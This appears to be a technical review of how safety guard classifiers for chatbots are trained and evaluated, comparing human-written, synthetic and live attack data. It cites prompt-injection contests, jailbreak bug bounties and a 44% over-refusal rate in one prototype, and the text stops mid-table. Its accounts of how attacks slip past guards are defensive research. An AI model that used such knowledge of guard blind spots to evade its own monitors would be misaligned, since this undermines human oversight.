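Developers often describe a dataset as human-annotated, which usually means that people judged the examples, not necessarily that people wrote them. Annotators can correct a bad label, but they can't add a case that is missing from the examples they are given.

*Aegis2.0* contains 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with replies. NVIDIA took the prompts from existing collections, including one from Anthropic, a set of jailbreaks and a collection made with AI-assisted red-teaming. Language models wrote the replies. About twelve human annotators then produced 86,736 labels over six months, with at least three for every sample. Reviewers audited 10–15% of each batch, and the annotators agreed with each other about 74% of the time.

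These annotators labelled whole conversations, so a harmful request followed by a polite refusal counted as unsafe even though the reply was safe. A jury of three language models therefore judged the replies in conversations that people had marked unsafe. Without the jury's labels, the guard's average F1 (a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) fell from about 0.8 to 0.653. The drop doesn't show that people judge replies worse than models do, because nobody had asked the annotators to judge the replies separately.

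Another ablation in *Aegis2.0* comes closer to isolating a human contribution. When no category fitted a harmful example, annotators could describe the harm in their own words. NVIDIA turned these notes into nine new categories, including malware and manipulation. Listing them in the guard's instructions raised its average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803, with the same training examples and safe or unsafe labels. But once NVIDIA added machine-written refusals to the training data, the guard did slightly better without the nine categories (0.813 against 0.808). The annotators found gaps in the taxonomy, but filling them didn't reliably improve the average score. That average could hide an improvement on a rare kind of harm.

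Three people labelled each of about 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies for *Granite Guardian*. Around 8,000 of the prompts came from Anthropic's older data and 2,000 were synthetic. The labellers agreed least about jailbreaks, at 0.725 for prompts and 0.670 for replies, compared with 0.863 for violence. The conference version of *Granite Guardian* adds that IBM combined the three votes in two ways. Under the strict rule, a prompt counted as unsafe if at least two people said so, and under the relaxed rule one was enough. The choice of rule affects blind spots because, if only one labeller recognises the neighbour request as a scam, only the relaxed rule marks it unsafe. The relaxed rule also produces more false alarms.

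The training set in *JavelinGuard* has 120,021 examples, drawn from prompts that people wrote for the purpose, public attack datasets and automated attacks. Datta and Rajasekar don't give the number of human-written prompts or test a version without them. Their best guard got 96.2% right on their own benchmark of hard cases and 82.4% on an outside test of attacks hidden in other text. The outside test has only 125 prompts and covers one kind of attack, so the gap may have little to do with who wrote the training data.

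### Comparing human data with the alternatives

Writing training posts against a live model may improve a classifier's accuracy, but the evidence is limited. Over the four rounds, Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers improved from 60% to 95% correct on HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 short test posts. Vidgen and colleagues caution that the tricks they gave their writers target many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck. The study also had no control group, so a classifier trained on just as many posts written without a live model might have improved as much.

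In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either against a live model or without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. If the result carries over to guards, writing against a live model may improve recall on deliberate attacks but make verdicts on ordinary messages worse, which a company would notice as false alarms.

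A longer process may avoid this trade-off. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports 20 rounds of adversarial data collection for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. On a test set compiled by experts, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary human examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied in wording and grammar. Wallace's team suggests that many rounds cover more of the task than one to three can. However, they used only a small set of passages, and a guard has to handle almost any subject.

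In both experiments, people wrote all of the examples. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared human with synthetic text by training classifiers on real or model-written examples for ten tasks. The classifiers trained on synthetic text performed worse on more subjective tasks, meaning those where people disagree more about the right label.

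Judging harm is fairly subjective. In Vidgen and colleagues' last two rounds, agreement was only 0.55 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Li's result therefore suggests that human text helps more in training guards than in, say, training models to sort news by topic. But none of Li's ten tasks involved guarding a chatbot, the human text wasn't red-team data, and generator models have improved a lot since 2023.

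More recent results favour synthetic data, at least when developers make it carefully. Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned a model to break a topic into detailed subtopics, searched for documents about each one, and wrote queries around the people and places in those documents. They then tested four mainstream language models on these queries, published human-written ones and generic synthetic ones. The detailed queries produced harmful or careless answers at least as often as the human-written ones, and up to five times as often in one comparison. So human-written text isn't necessarily harder for a model than synthetic text.

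People were still closely involved, because the model that produced the subtopics had learned from 2,576 examples by human experts, in five languages. Rashid and colleagues measured the behaviour of chatbots, as judged by another language model. They also ran three guards on the self-harm queries and report serious weaknesses, but they didn't train a guard on either kind of data.

*BARRED* (2026) trained guards on synthetic data, starting from a task description and a few unlabelled examples. Its 3-billion-parameter guards matched or beat much larger guards and general-purpose models on four tasks. This is good evidence that synthetic data can produce an accurate guard for a custom policy. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of human examples, because the models also differ in size and training. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025)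 combined human and synthetic data, with people guiding the initial examples and models expanding them. Any gap in the initial examples could carry over to the larger set.

These studies measured the accuracy of individual classifiers or how often attacks succeed, not co-failure, so they can't show whether a guard trained on human attacks catches what a guard trained on synthetic attacks misses. To find out, a developer would need to train one guard on each kind of data, with the same base model, policy and labellers. If people labelled one set and a language model the other, a difference in labelling could look like a benefit of human writing. A third guard, trained on attacks from a second human crew, would also help. If the two human-trained guards differ from each other as much as either differs from the one trained on synthetic attacks, the developer could get the same benefit by changing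 the crew or its instructions.

### What it costs

Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, and the German project paid over 30 Swiss francs an hour. Vidgen and colleagues don't report total hours, but if each post took ten minutes of paid time to write and check, which is a guess, their dataset cost about £110,000 in wages, plus the cost of training, meetings and the web platform. They also needed people who knew where to find real hateful posts and how to rework them.

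Collecting human-written examples is also slow. Both hate-speech projects took four months. In the German one, each round of writing lasted two to four weeks, with breaks to analyse the results. A small guard can be ready within hours once the data exist, so collection is the slow part of responding to a new kind of attack. Attack attempts against a running system arrive without this delay.

Writing red-team data can be distressing. Vidgen and colleagues made their later rounds more realistic by sending writers to hateful forums, which also exposed them to more abuse. For *Aegis2.0*, NVIDIA accepted only volunteers, had them sign an acknowledgement that the material could be disturbing, and met each of them regularly to check that they were comfortable continuing. These precautions are sensible, but they limit who takes part. Vidgen and colleagues say they kept their crew small because of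 the effort of hiring people, training them and protecting their welfare. A classifier learns a small crew's habits more easily, so a varied dataset needs more writers, and looking after them properly makes it more expensive.

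## Does drawing on several generator models help?

A language model can write thousands of training examples in the time a person takes to write a few, and developers don't need to search hateful forums for ideas. But a model, like a person, tends to repeat certain patterns in its writing, so using several models may fill gaps that one would leave. How much of that variety reaches the guard depends on what the developer does with the text afterwards.

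### From a policy to a training set

A typical pipeline for synthetic guard data has five steps:

1. **Define the policy.** The developer divides the policy into specific kinds of violation and writes a definition of each. If nobody lists a kind, the generators probably won't write about it, however many there are.
2. **Prompt the generator.** The developer gives a model one definition, perhaps with an example, and asks for new cases. The model may stick to typical cases or refuse. It may also write something so mild that it no longer breaks the policy.
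3. **Write pairs.** For each harmful example, the model writes a harmless one in similar words. A message asking an elderly neighbour for her bank login might go with one offering her a lift to the bank. Without such pairs, a guard could learn to flag any mention of neighbours and banks.
4. **Filter by label.** Another model labels each example, and the developer discards those whose label disagrees with what the generator was asked to write.
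5. **Remove duplicates.** Software compares the wording of the examples and deletes near-copies. It can't recognise two differently worded versions of the same scam.

Adding generators changes only who writes the examples. The definitions and the labelling model stay the same unless the developer varies them as well.

Refusals are probably the easiest gap to fill by using several generators. NVIDIA avoided them for *Aegis2.0* by choosing an older, compliant model, but a developer with several generators can use one to write what another refuses. For gaps that come from models' habits, the benefit depends on how much those habits overlap. Suppose each of four models omits 20% of the scams in use. If their gaps are independent, the combined data lacks 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of scams. If half of each model's gap is common to all four, the combined data lacks at least 10%, and a fifth model with the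 same common gap won't fill that 10%. Some overlap is likely, since models from different developers have a lot in common.

A better prompt can also fill gaps without a second generator. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small guards for two financial applications at JPMorgan. The harmless training examples were real user queries and the unsafe ones were all synthetic, so a guard could have done well in training just by recognising machine-written text. To make the synthetic queries more realistic, the team had another model try to tell them from real ones, and used its explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt.

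Lakara and colleagues then tested the guards on real queries that people had labelled. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries. Compared with data from a single round of prompting, the revised data raised macro F1 from 0.86 to 0.92 on prompt injection (text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions) and from 0.45 to 0.66 on off-topic questions. The off-topic guard was still weak. It was correct on 76% of queries, and passing every query would have been correct on 77%. These accuracy results for single guards suggest that a developer should compare adding a second generator with improving the first one's prompt, since both take effort.

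### Seventy-four generators and one family of judges

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest case here, a guard from Ant Group that screens for attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection, credential theft and dangerous tool use. The guard's policy lists 185 specific risks, 160 in users' queries and 25 in agents' replies.

In the first round, 74 open models wrote harmful and harmless pairs from the definitions. The team then took at most one harmful example per model for each risk and gave each one to all 74 models as a seed for more examples. It kept about 1,000 of the new examples per risk, balanced across the generators. A translation model put each English example into Chinese and one other language. After the checks, the training set contained 935,405 queries and 274,034 replies in 133 languages.

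The team released guards in four sizes, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. All of them scored at least 94% F1 on the team's own benchmarks. On a test adapted from five public datasets, the 9-billion-parameter guard scored 91.29%, compared with 84.67% for the best of ten rival guards.

A guard that flagged everything in that external test would get an F1 of about 80.5%, because about two thirds of the items are harmful. Based on the published precision and recall, the 9-billion-parameter guard caught 98% of the harmful items but also flagged about a third of the harmless ones. On the team's own query benchmark, it flagged only about 4% of harmless items, so its false-positive rate seems to depend heavily on where the text came from. *SingGuard-NSFA* still did much better on the external test than the best rival, which flagged roughly 73% of the harmless items.

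Some of those false alarms may be debatable, because the team selected source examples that carried a recognisable risk. The harmless third therefore appears to consist largely of items that seven language models later voted harmless. Two of those models had also checked the training labels. This is only partly a cross-source test, because the text comes from outside but the policy and part of the labelling don't. Its 3,435 items come from 562 English originals, mostly through translation, so it is less informative than its size suggests.

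None of the three ablations in *SingGuard-NSFA* varies the number of generators, so they can't show whether 74 generators are better than ten or one. The training-data ablation compares the first round of examples, the second round, and both together, and all 74 models could contribute to each. The largest guard scored 90.23%, 91.37% and 91.29% respectively on the external test.

Another ablation suggests that guards learn the policy well from the data, whatever the reason. The team left Meta's Llama Guard 3 unchanged and trained small classifiers on its internal activations using the same data. Recall on the query benchmark rose from 52.5% to 94.1%. On the external test, F1 rose only from 82.28% to 85.26%, and precision fell. Most rival guards were built for a different policy, so part of *SingGuard-NSFA*'s lead on its own benchmarks comes from training on the risks those benchmarks cover.

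Labelling used a narrower range of models than generation did. Qwen3.5-122B labelled all of the examples, and a larger model from the same family checked them again. If either model disagreed with an example's existing label, the team discarded the example. The team fine-tuned the guard itself from smaller Qwen3.5 models.

This filter removes many bad labels, but it can also remove the cases that extra generators were supposed to supply. In a similar pipeline for fraud, one generator might write the neighbour request as a harmful example, but the developer would discard it if the labelling model marked it safe. A developer could avoid this by sending disagreements to people, as Mo and colleagues did when their three labelling models disagreed, though that brings back some of the cost of human work.

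### What the extra generators cost

The first round of generation in *SingGuard-NSFA* takes up to 13,690 requests, one for each pairing of model and definition. In the second round, 74 models can each respond to up to 13,690 seeds, for up to about a million requests. Checking takes even more, at least 2.4 million judgments, because each of the 1.2 million surviving examples went through at least two rounds of labelling. That count excludes judgments on discarded examples.

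If each request or judgment uses 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a guess, writing takes about a billion tokens and checking at least 2.4 billion. A developer could use fewer by seeding only some of the generators in the second round, since that round's token use grows with the square of the number of models.

Some filters remove far more examples than others. The team lost only about 1,000 of 1.2 million examples when it removed near-duplicates between the two rounds. That suggests the wording varied a lot, but it isn't evidence that the second round contained new kinds of attack. By contrast, in Ankush Checkervarty's study of probes, one of four models lost about two thirds of its attack attempts because it produced invalid message formats.

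Each generator also has its own licence. Some providers forbid customers from using model output to train competing models, and open models can have conditions too. A developer with 74 generators has to check that every licence allows the intended use, and record which model generated each example in case a licence turns out not to allow it.

### Pooling four generators

The same probe study, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), tests pooling more directly. Checkervarty trained probes on text from four generators (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B), separately and together. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the probes are much simpler than a fine-tuned guard.

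Each probe uses the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to predict whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, or whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested the probes on 6,462 conversations from fourteen evaluation sets adapted from existing datasets.

The scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. It summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure what share of cases a probe would miss at a particular threshold, or whether two probes miss the same cases.

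Each generator wrote examples from a general prompt, which contained a definition of the concept and one contrasting example. Checkervarty combined sets of 50 such examples in every possible way, and the effect of pooling depended on the concept:

- On high-stakes situations, mean AUROC rose steadily from 0.838 with one generator to 0.939 with all four. The full pool beat the best single generator on all four evaluation sets.
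- On harmful replies, pooling made almost no difference.
- On instruction-following, the full pool did worse than Llama alone on four of the six evaluation sets.

Something about the mix of generators seems to have improved the score on high-stakes situations. A pool of four sets has 200 examples rather than 50, but size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. With 170 examples from the general prompt, the four generators individually scored between 0.846 and 0.881, and with 590 examples the best reached only 0.900. Checkervarty repeated the comparison with sets of 600, and the score again rose with the number of generators, from 0.884 to 0.933.

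Adding a paragraph to the prompt that described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets helped about as much. The table shows single-generator scores as the range across the four generators, each with 590 examples. The last column gives the scores of probes trained on conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets.

| Concept | One generator, general prompt | Four generators pooled, general prompt | One generator, detailed prompt | Same sources as the test |
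|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.842–0.900 | 0.939 (200 examples) | 0.926–0.948 | 0.961 (590 examples) |
| Harmful replies | 0.871–0.894 | Almost no change from pooling | 0.857–0.907 | 0.948 (170 examples) |
| Instruction-following | 0.665–0.789 | Worse than Llama alone on 4 of 6 sets | 0.710–0.932 | 0.969 (300 examples) |

On high-stakes situations, one generator given a good description of the expected conversations therefore matched four generators given no such description. Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompt with knowledge of the evaluation sets, so pooling may be more useful when a developer doesn't know what users will send. But even the general-prompt probes had a slight advantage, because the decision about when to stop training used other conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets.

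### Why pooling helped only one concept

All four generators seem to have had the same gap on instruction-following. The evaluation sets for this category cover specific failures that the general prompt doesn't describe, such as answering the previous question again or contradicting a document the user supplied. Pooling the large sets changed the score by no more than 0.014, but naming the failures in the detailed prompt raised it by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. Adding generators may therefore not fill the gap when the developer's prompt leaves out a kind of case.

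Pooling can also mix good training data with bad. With 80 examples from the general prompt, Llama's probe scored 0.778 on instruction-following, while the other three scored between 0.552 and 0.592, not far above guessing. Adding the other models' examples to Llama's probably diluted the useful ones.

A developer can't reliably pick the best generator once and use it for everything, because the ranking changes with the task and the number of examples. Under the detailed prompt, DeepSeek beat Llama on instruction-following by 0.05 with 590 examples, but trailed it by 0.08 with 80. For harmful replies, Llama was the worst generator at every size from 30 examples up. Pooling generators partly protects against a bad choice, but sometimes does worse than using the best one alone.

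Checkervarty's main finding is about kinds of conversation, not generators. A probe trained only on the same kind of conversation as the test needed just 7 to 11 synthetic examples per concept to make half of its eventual improvement. When the training set mixed all the kinds, the probe needed about 8 examples for high-stakes situations, 18 for harmful replies and 117 for instruction-following.

The difference comes mostly from how much training on one kind of example helps with another. When Checkervarty removed the synthetic examples of the kind being tested, the high-stakes probes kept 95% of their improvement and the harmful-reply probes kept 90%, but the instruction-following probes kept only two thirds. A missing kind of example is therefore much more likely to leave a blind spot for some concepts than for others. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had no dedicated training class for extremism, and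 other kinds of examples may explain its success there.

The choice of generator had little effect on how many examples a probe needed. Across all concepts, it explained 3–5% of the variation, while the concept and evaluation set together explained 42–45%. Within instruction-following alone, though, the generator explained 22–25%, about as much as the evaluation set. So the generator may matter most where one kind of example can't substitute for another.

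Other research on probes also finds that the answer depends on the behaviour being detected. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026), Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied training data that the monitored model hadn't written. According to Checkervarty's summary, they found that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour" and was largest for behaviours defined by the intent of a reply rather than its surface form. They also concluded that a probe may need much more diverse training data to work in a new domain. If the finding about intent carries over to guards, the origin of the data may matter more for a case like the neighbour request, where the harm lies in the purpose, than for openly abusive messages.

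### Generated examples against real ones

Adding more synthetic examples doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of realism. Checkervarty fitted curves to the results and estimated that probes trained on real examples of the right kind would level off at 0.99 to 1.00. Those trained on generated examples of the same kind would typically level off between 0.84 and 0.96, with the lowest scores on instruction-following.

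Prompts can close part of this gap. Claude Opus 5 read conversations from six of the evaluation sets and wrote five prompts for each set, which DeepSeek then used to generate examples. Within one evaluation set, the final scores differed by as much as 0.23 depending on the prompt, so the same generator can produce much better or worse data.

The "real" comparison data is slightly misnamed, however, because some examples contain template refusals or text that language models had rewritten. The examples also came from the same sources as the evaluation sets, so their advantage comes at least partly from matching the test. A developer who collects real conversations from one product can't assume that they would be as useful for another.

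### When the generators attack the probe

Developers can also have a generator look for a probe's mistakes, much as Vidgen and colleagues had people do with a hate-speech classifier. Checkervarty gave each of the four generators a description of a probe trained on 50 of that generator's examples, and asked it to write conversations that the probe would misjudge. GPT-5.1 decided which attempts had succeeded. Checkervarty added most of the clear successes to the training data, each with a slightly edited version that had the opposite label, and then trained a new probe. This was repeated for ten rounds of about 150 attempts for each type of error.

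When the attackers also had the detailed description of the evaluation sets, average AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.867 on instruction-following and from 0.850 to 0.902 on high-stakes situations. It barely changed on harmful replies, from 0.876 to 0.878. No attacked probe outperformed the best probe trained on prompted examples alone for the same concept.

The lack of progress on harmful replies may be partly due to wrong test labels, which more training examples can't fix. The remaining errors were concentrated in one evaluation set, drawn from Anthropic's conversation data. A language model audited labels in that set and rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because they reflected the user's request instead of the assistant's reply.

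Pooling the successful attacks didn't reliably help either. On high-stakes situations, when the attackers had only the general description, adding two attackers' successes to their combined starting data lowered AUROC by 0.05, and adding three attackers' successes lowered it by 0.12. On instruction-following with the detailed description, the successes helped, but the gain shrank from 0.10 with one attacker to 0.04 with three. This differs from the result of pooling the ordinary examples, and it suggests that variety among generators isn't useful in itself. Attacks on one probe's weaknesses may not be representative of the conversations that another probe will have to judge.

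### Different words, similar content

Judging a mixed dataset by how varied its text looks can mislead, as *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) shows. Schaffelder and Gatt started with about 15,000 questions and human answers, and had language models write new answers. A single Llama model wrote all the answers in one version of the dataset, while four models from different developers each wrote a share in another. They then fine-tuned chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version.

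Using several sources preserved some variety. The resulting models used a wider range of words than those trained on a single source, and were better at predicting text that people had written. The effect on the variety of meanings was smaller. Even before fine-tuning, answers from different models scored almost the same on semantic diversity, a measure of how far apart their meanings are. Schaffelder and Gatt think this is because a question largely determines the content of its answer.

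A policy definition may constrain guard data in the same way. Four models given the same definition of fraud could write phishing emails about a parcel, a tax refund, a frozen account and a lottery prize. The vocabulary would vary, but the neighbour request would still be missing.

The study's safety results are mixed too. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on answers from a single small model gave a disproportionate share of the harmful, well-written responses to jailbreaks. For the 70-billion-parameter models, using several sources became riskier as the source models got larger. These results are about chat models' behavior rather than guards' accuracy, and a language model scored the responses. The single source was also always a Llama model, the same family as the models being fine-tuned. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity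 from that of mixing different styles and safety training.

Test data can have the same superficial variety. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 4,053 conversations in Chinese and English, in which people wrote the user's messages and GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM wrote the replies. It used three assistants to avoid a bias towards one model's peculiarities, which is sensible because the attackers adapted each message to the previous reply. But the attacks still came from people using the same seven methods and six categories of harm.

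Word entropy, a measure of how varied a text's vocabulary is, can rise when three assistants phrase the same refusal differently. A higher score doesn't show whether a guard that misjudges one of those conversations would judge the others correctly.

### The comparison that is missing

Checkervarty's results on high-stakes situations hint that different generators can lead to different errors. If a probe learns more from four small sets together than from a single large one, each generator probably contributes something the others lack. Two probes trained on different generators might then misjudge different conversations. But pooling the sets might also have helped by diluting each generator's oddities, even if no probe could catch what another missed. Average AUROC doesn't show which explanation is right.

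Checkervarty has released the generated examples and the evaluation sets, so testing this would take fairly little work. A researcher could split each generator's 600 examples in half, train a probe on each half, and compare how many errors two probes share when their examples come from different generators and when they come from the same one.

The high-stakes sets contain about 2,200 positive examples, which should be enough to detect a substantial difference. The harmful-reply sets contain only 433, so a modest reduction in shared errors could easily go unnoticed there. A fine-tuned guard would need its own test, because training can change its internal representations, while these probes all read the same fixed activations.

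## What does data from live attacks add?

People who attack a running system choose their own methods, while commissioned writers and language models that generate attacks follow a developer's instructions. Developers can collect live attempts from deployment logs, which record what ordinary users typed; bug bounties, which pay for attacks that work; and public contests or games with a leaderboard.

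These attackers also adapt to the guard. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. The organisers told contestants how each guard worked. Teams that beat a text classifier failed 89 times on average before their first success, and teams that beat a language model acting as judge failed 506 times. Vidgen and colleagues' writers could also see a classifier's verdicts, but there were only 20 writers.

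Contests and bounties usually let attackers choose the method but not the goal. In most levels of the email contest, everyone tried to make the assistant send the same one-word message to the same address. Nobody in such a contest would write the request about the elderly neighbour. It could turn up in a deployment log, but reviewers would have no reason to look at it if the guard had let it through.

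### The misses that a log hides

Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful prompts and the guard flags 900 of them. If reviewers read only the flagged prompts, the new training set will contain none of the 100 misses. The guard will also appear to have 100% recall on that set, although its recall on the full log is 90%.

Suppose also that each guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table compares four ways to spend about the same amount of reviewing time.

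| What reviewers read | Prompts read | Misses found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the guard flagged | about 10,900 | 0 |
| A random 1% of the log | 10,000 | about 1 |
| Prompts the guard passed but a very different guard flagged | about 10,000 | 60 |
| Prompts the guard passed but a similar guard flagged | about 10,000 | 5 |

The 60 and the 5 are assumptions. A random audit is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on any guard's judgment, but it has a 37% chance of finding no misses. Reading 10,000 prompts at half a minute each takes about 83 hours, and finding 60 misses by random audit would take about 5,000 hours.

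Retraining on such a log can preserve a blind spot. It can also make the blind spot worse if the developer uses the prompts the guard let through as examples of harmless text, because the 100 attacks it missed are then mislabeled as harmless.

A second guard finds far more of the first guard's misses, but not the ones it shares. Retraining the first guard on the 60 that the second guard caught would therefore help a company that runs only the first guard, but not one that already runs both, since both would still miss the other 40.

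User reports don't depend on a guard, but they need someone who knows about the harm and wants to report it. The person who asked for the messages to the neighbour won't report them, and the neighbour doesn't know that a chatbot wrote them.

Developers can also label a prompt by what the assistant did in response. Abdelnabi's team recorded whether the assistant tried to send an email, regardless of what the guards had decided. In the contest's first phase, about 41,000 submissions triggered the email tool. The guards had flagged 34,000 of them and passed 7,200, although some of those 7,200 faced no detector. Reviewers who read only flagged submissions would have missed the ones that passed.

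Labels based on outcomes miss attacks that fail against one model but might work against another. Only 4% of the undetected submissions triggered the tool, compared with 19% of the detected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between evading a guard and achieving the attack's goal, though some contestants were just testing the defences.

### Anthropic's bug bounty and what followed

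*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of guards that Anthropic trained mainly on synthetic data. The team began with a "constitution", a policy listing permitted and forbidden content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and replies for each category. The team then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and had a model generate attacks from descriptions of known techniques. For harmless examples, the team used material from outside contractors rather than users' conversations.

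Anthropic then invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack the guards. It estimates that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Their task was to find a single method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports answered more than six at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five.

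This success had a serious drawback, since the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, and that many high-scoring answers were less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. One apparent success on all ten questions was due to a software fault that let a reply continue after the guard had flagged it. A developer who trained a guard on every successful report would therefore train it on some wrong labels, and no training data could have fixed the software fault.

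For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and disguised the training examples in more ways. Under a policy on chemical weapons, the new guards raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The system blocked more than 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% without the guards. These attacks used techniques that were absent from the training disguises, and some were new. This is fairly strong evidence that mostly synthetic training data can prepare guards for unfamiliar attacks. The 95% figure may slightly overstate the guards' performance, because Anthropic chose the thresholds that worked best on its own collection of attacks.

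Later red-teaming changed the guards' design more than their training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, reports attacks in which the prompt got past the input guard and the reply could look harmless when read without the prompt. Neither guard had access to both the prompt and the reply, so the two could miss the same attack even if their training data had been completely different. The team replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with its prompt. They used their standard input classifier for this, without any special training.

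Two further versions of the system use less compute. The final one screens every exchange with a probe and sends suspicious ones to a larger guard. The table shows how often red-teamers found a serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Red-team queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
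|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final version, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, testers would find about four weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the main model along the way. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the two-stage version, so finding none in a bounty doesn't prove that none exist. The fall in false alarms is clearer, with the final version flagging 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

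Some live attacks seem to have gone into the training data. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose data had never been used for training, which implies that other red-teamers' data had. They don't compare guards trained with and without such data, so we can't attribute the improvement to it.

### Retraining on a few observed attacks

Developers can also retrain a guard each time somebody finds a new attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how few examples this takes. They used software to produce attacks by six known methods, so these were stand-ins for attacks by real users. The procedure had three steps:

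1. The defender observes one successful attack by each method.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The defender fine-tunes a guard, here Llama Guard 2, on the attacks, the imitations and ordinary prompts.

After retraining, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks by the same methods and by 93.6% for altered versions of those methods. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard was retrained without them, compared with 1.3% when it was retrained on the full set.

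Each altered version is a variant of a method that the guard had already seen, although Peng and colleagues call these versions "out-of-distribution". The test therefore shows how well a guard learns to recognise a known method, but not whether it would catch a new one. It also can't show whether two guards fail together, because it measures how often attacks succeed against a model with one guard.

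The training data is "live" only in a limited sense, since a model may write a thousand imitations of one observed attack. If a company retrains two guards on imitations from the same model, both may learn to detect the variants that model produces and miss the same others.

Retraining on live attacks also requires detecting the first successful one. Peng's team assumes that a slower check can find harmful replies after they have reached the user, and uses a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge has blind spots of its own, so an attack that gets past both the guard and the judge never reaches the training set. The team also warns that rapid retraining may not be enough where a single harmful reply can do serious damage.

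### What guards learn from contests

Contest data can make a guard look much better than it is. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets, including Mosscap, a collection of attempts to get a password out of a model. A probe trained with Mosscap included caught 99.5% of the attacks in Mosscap's official test set, but one trained without it caught only 79.4% of a sample from Mosscap. When the email contest's attacks were left out of training, the probe caught 71.4% of them. At the same threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts.

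One possible reason for the gap is that both collections contain only attacks. A guard can classify every example in them correctly by recognising the contest, without learning what makes a message an attack. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the results, so he doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

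*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) supplies the missing harmless examples. A language model rewrote each of 272 attack emails from the contest without the attack, so a guard can't rely on the topic or setting to identify attacks. It might still learn to tell human writing from a model's, the same risk Lakara and colleagues faced when all their unsafe queries were synthetic.

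The email contest shows attackers adapting to new defences. Between the two phases, Microsoft updated its text classifier. The new version caught 67.8% of the first phase's attacks, up from 60.4%, but only 48.7% of the second phase's. The organisers also used the first phase's attacks to build a blocklist that recognises paraphrases. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models under attack. But the organisers had changed at least six things at once, and acknowledge they can't tell how much each one contributed.

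These results all measure either the accuracy of individual guards or the success of attacks on a whole system. They don't show whether adding contest data to a guard's training helps it catch attacks that another guard misses.

### Whether two guards miss the same live attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the guards on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, and reported the share caught by each guard alone and by guards in combination. From these figures, readers can calculate how often pairs of guards missed the same attacks.

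Three of the guards are useful here. One is Microsoft's original text classifier, which the company trained on its own private dataset. The other two are probes that compare a language model's activations before and after it reads an email. The older probe uses Phi-3 and the newer one uses Phi-4 (the names are unrelated to the correlation phi). Both probes were trained on the same data.

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

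| Pair | Individual miss rates | Joint miss rate | Rate if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and older probe | 39.6%, 23.9% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 0.07 |
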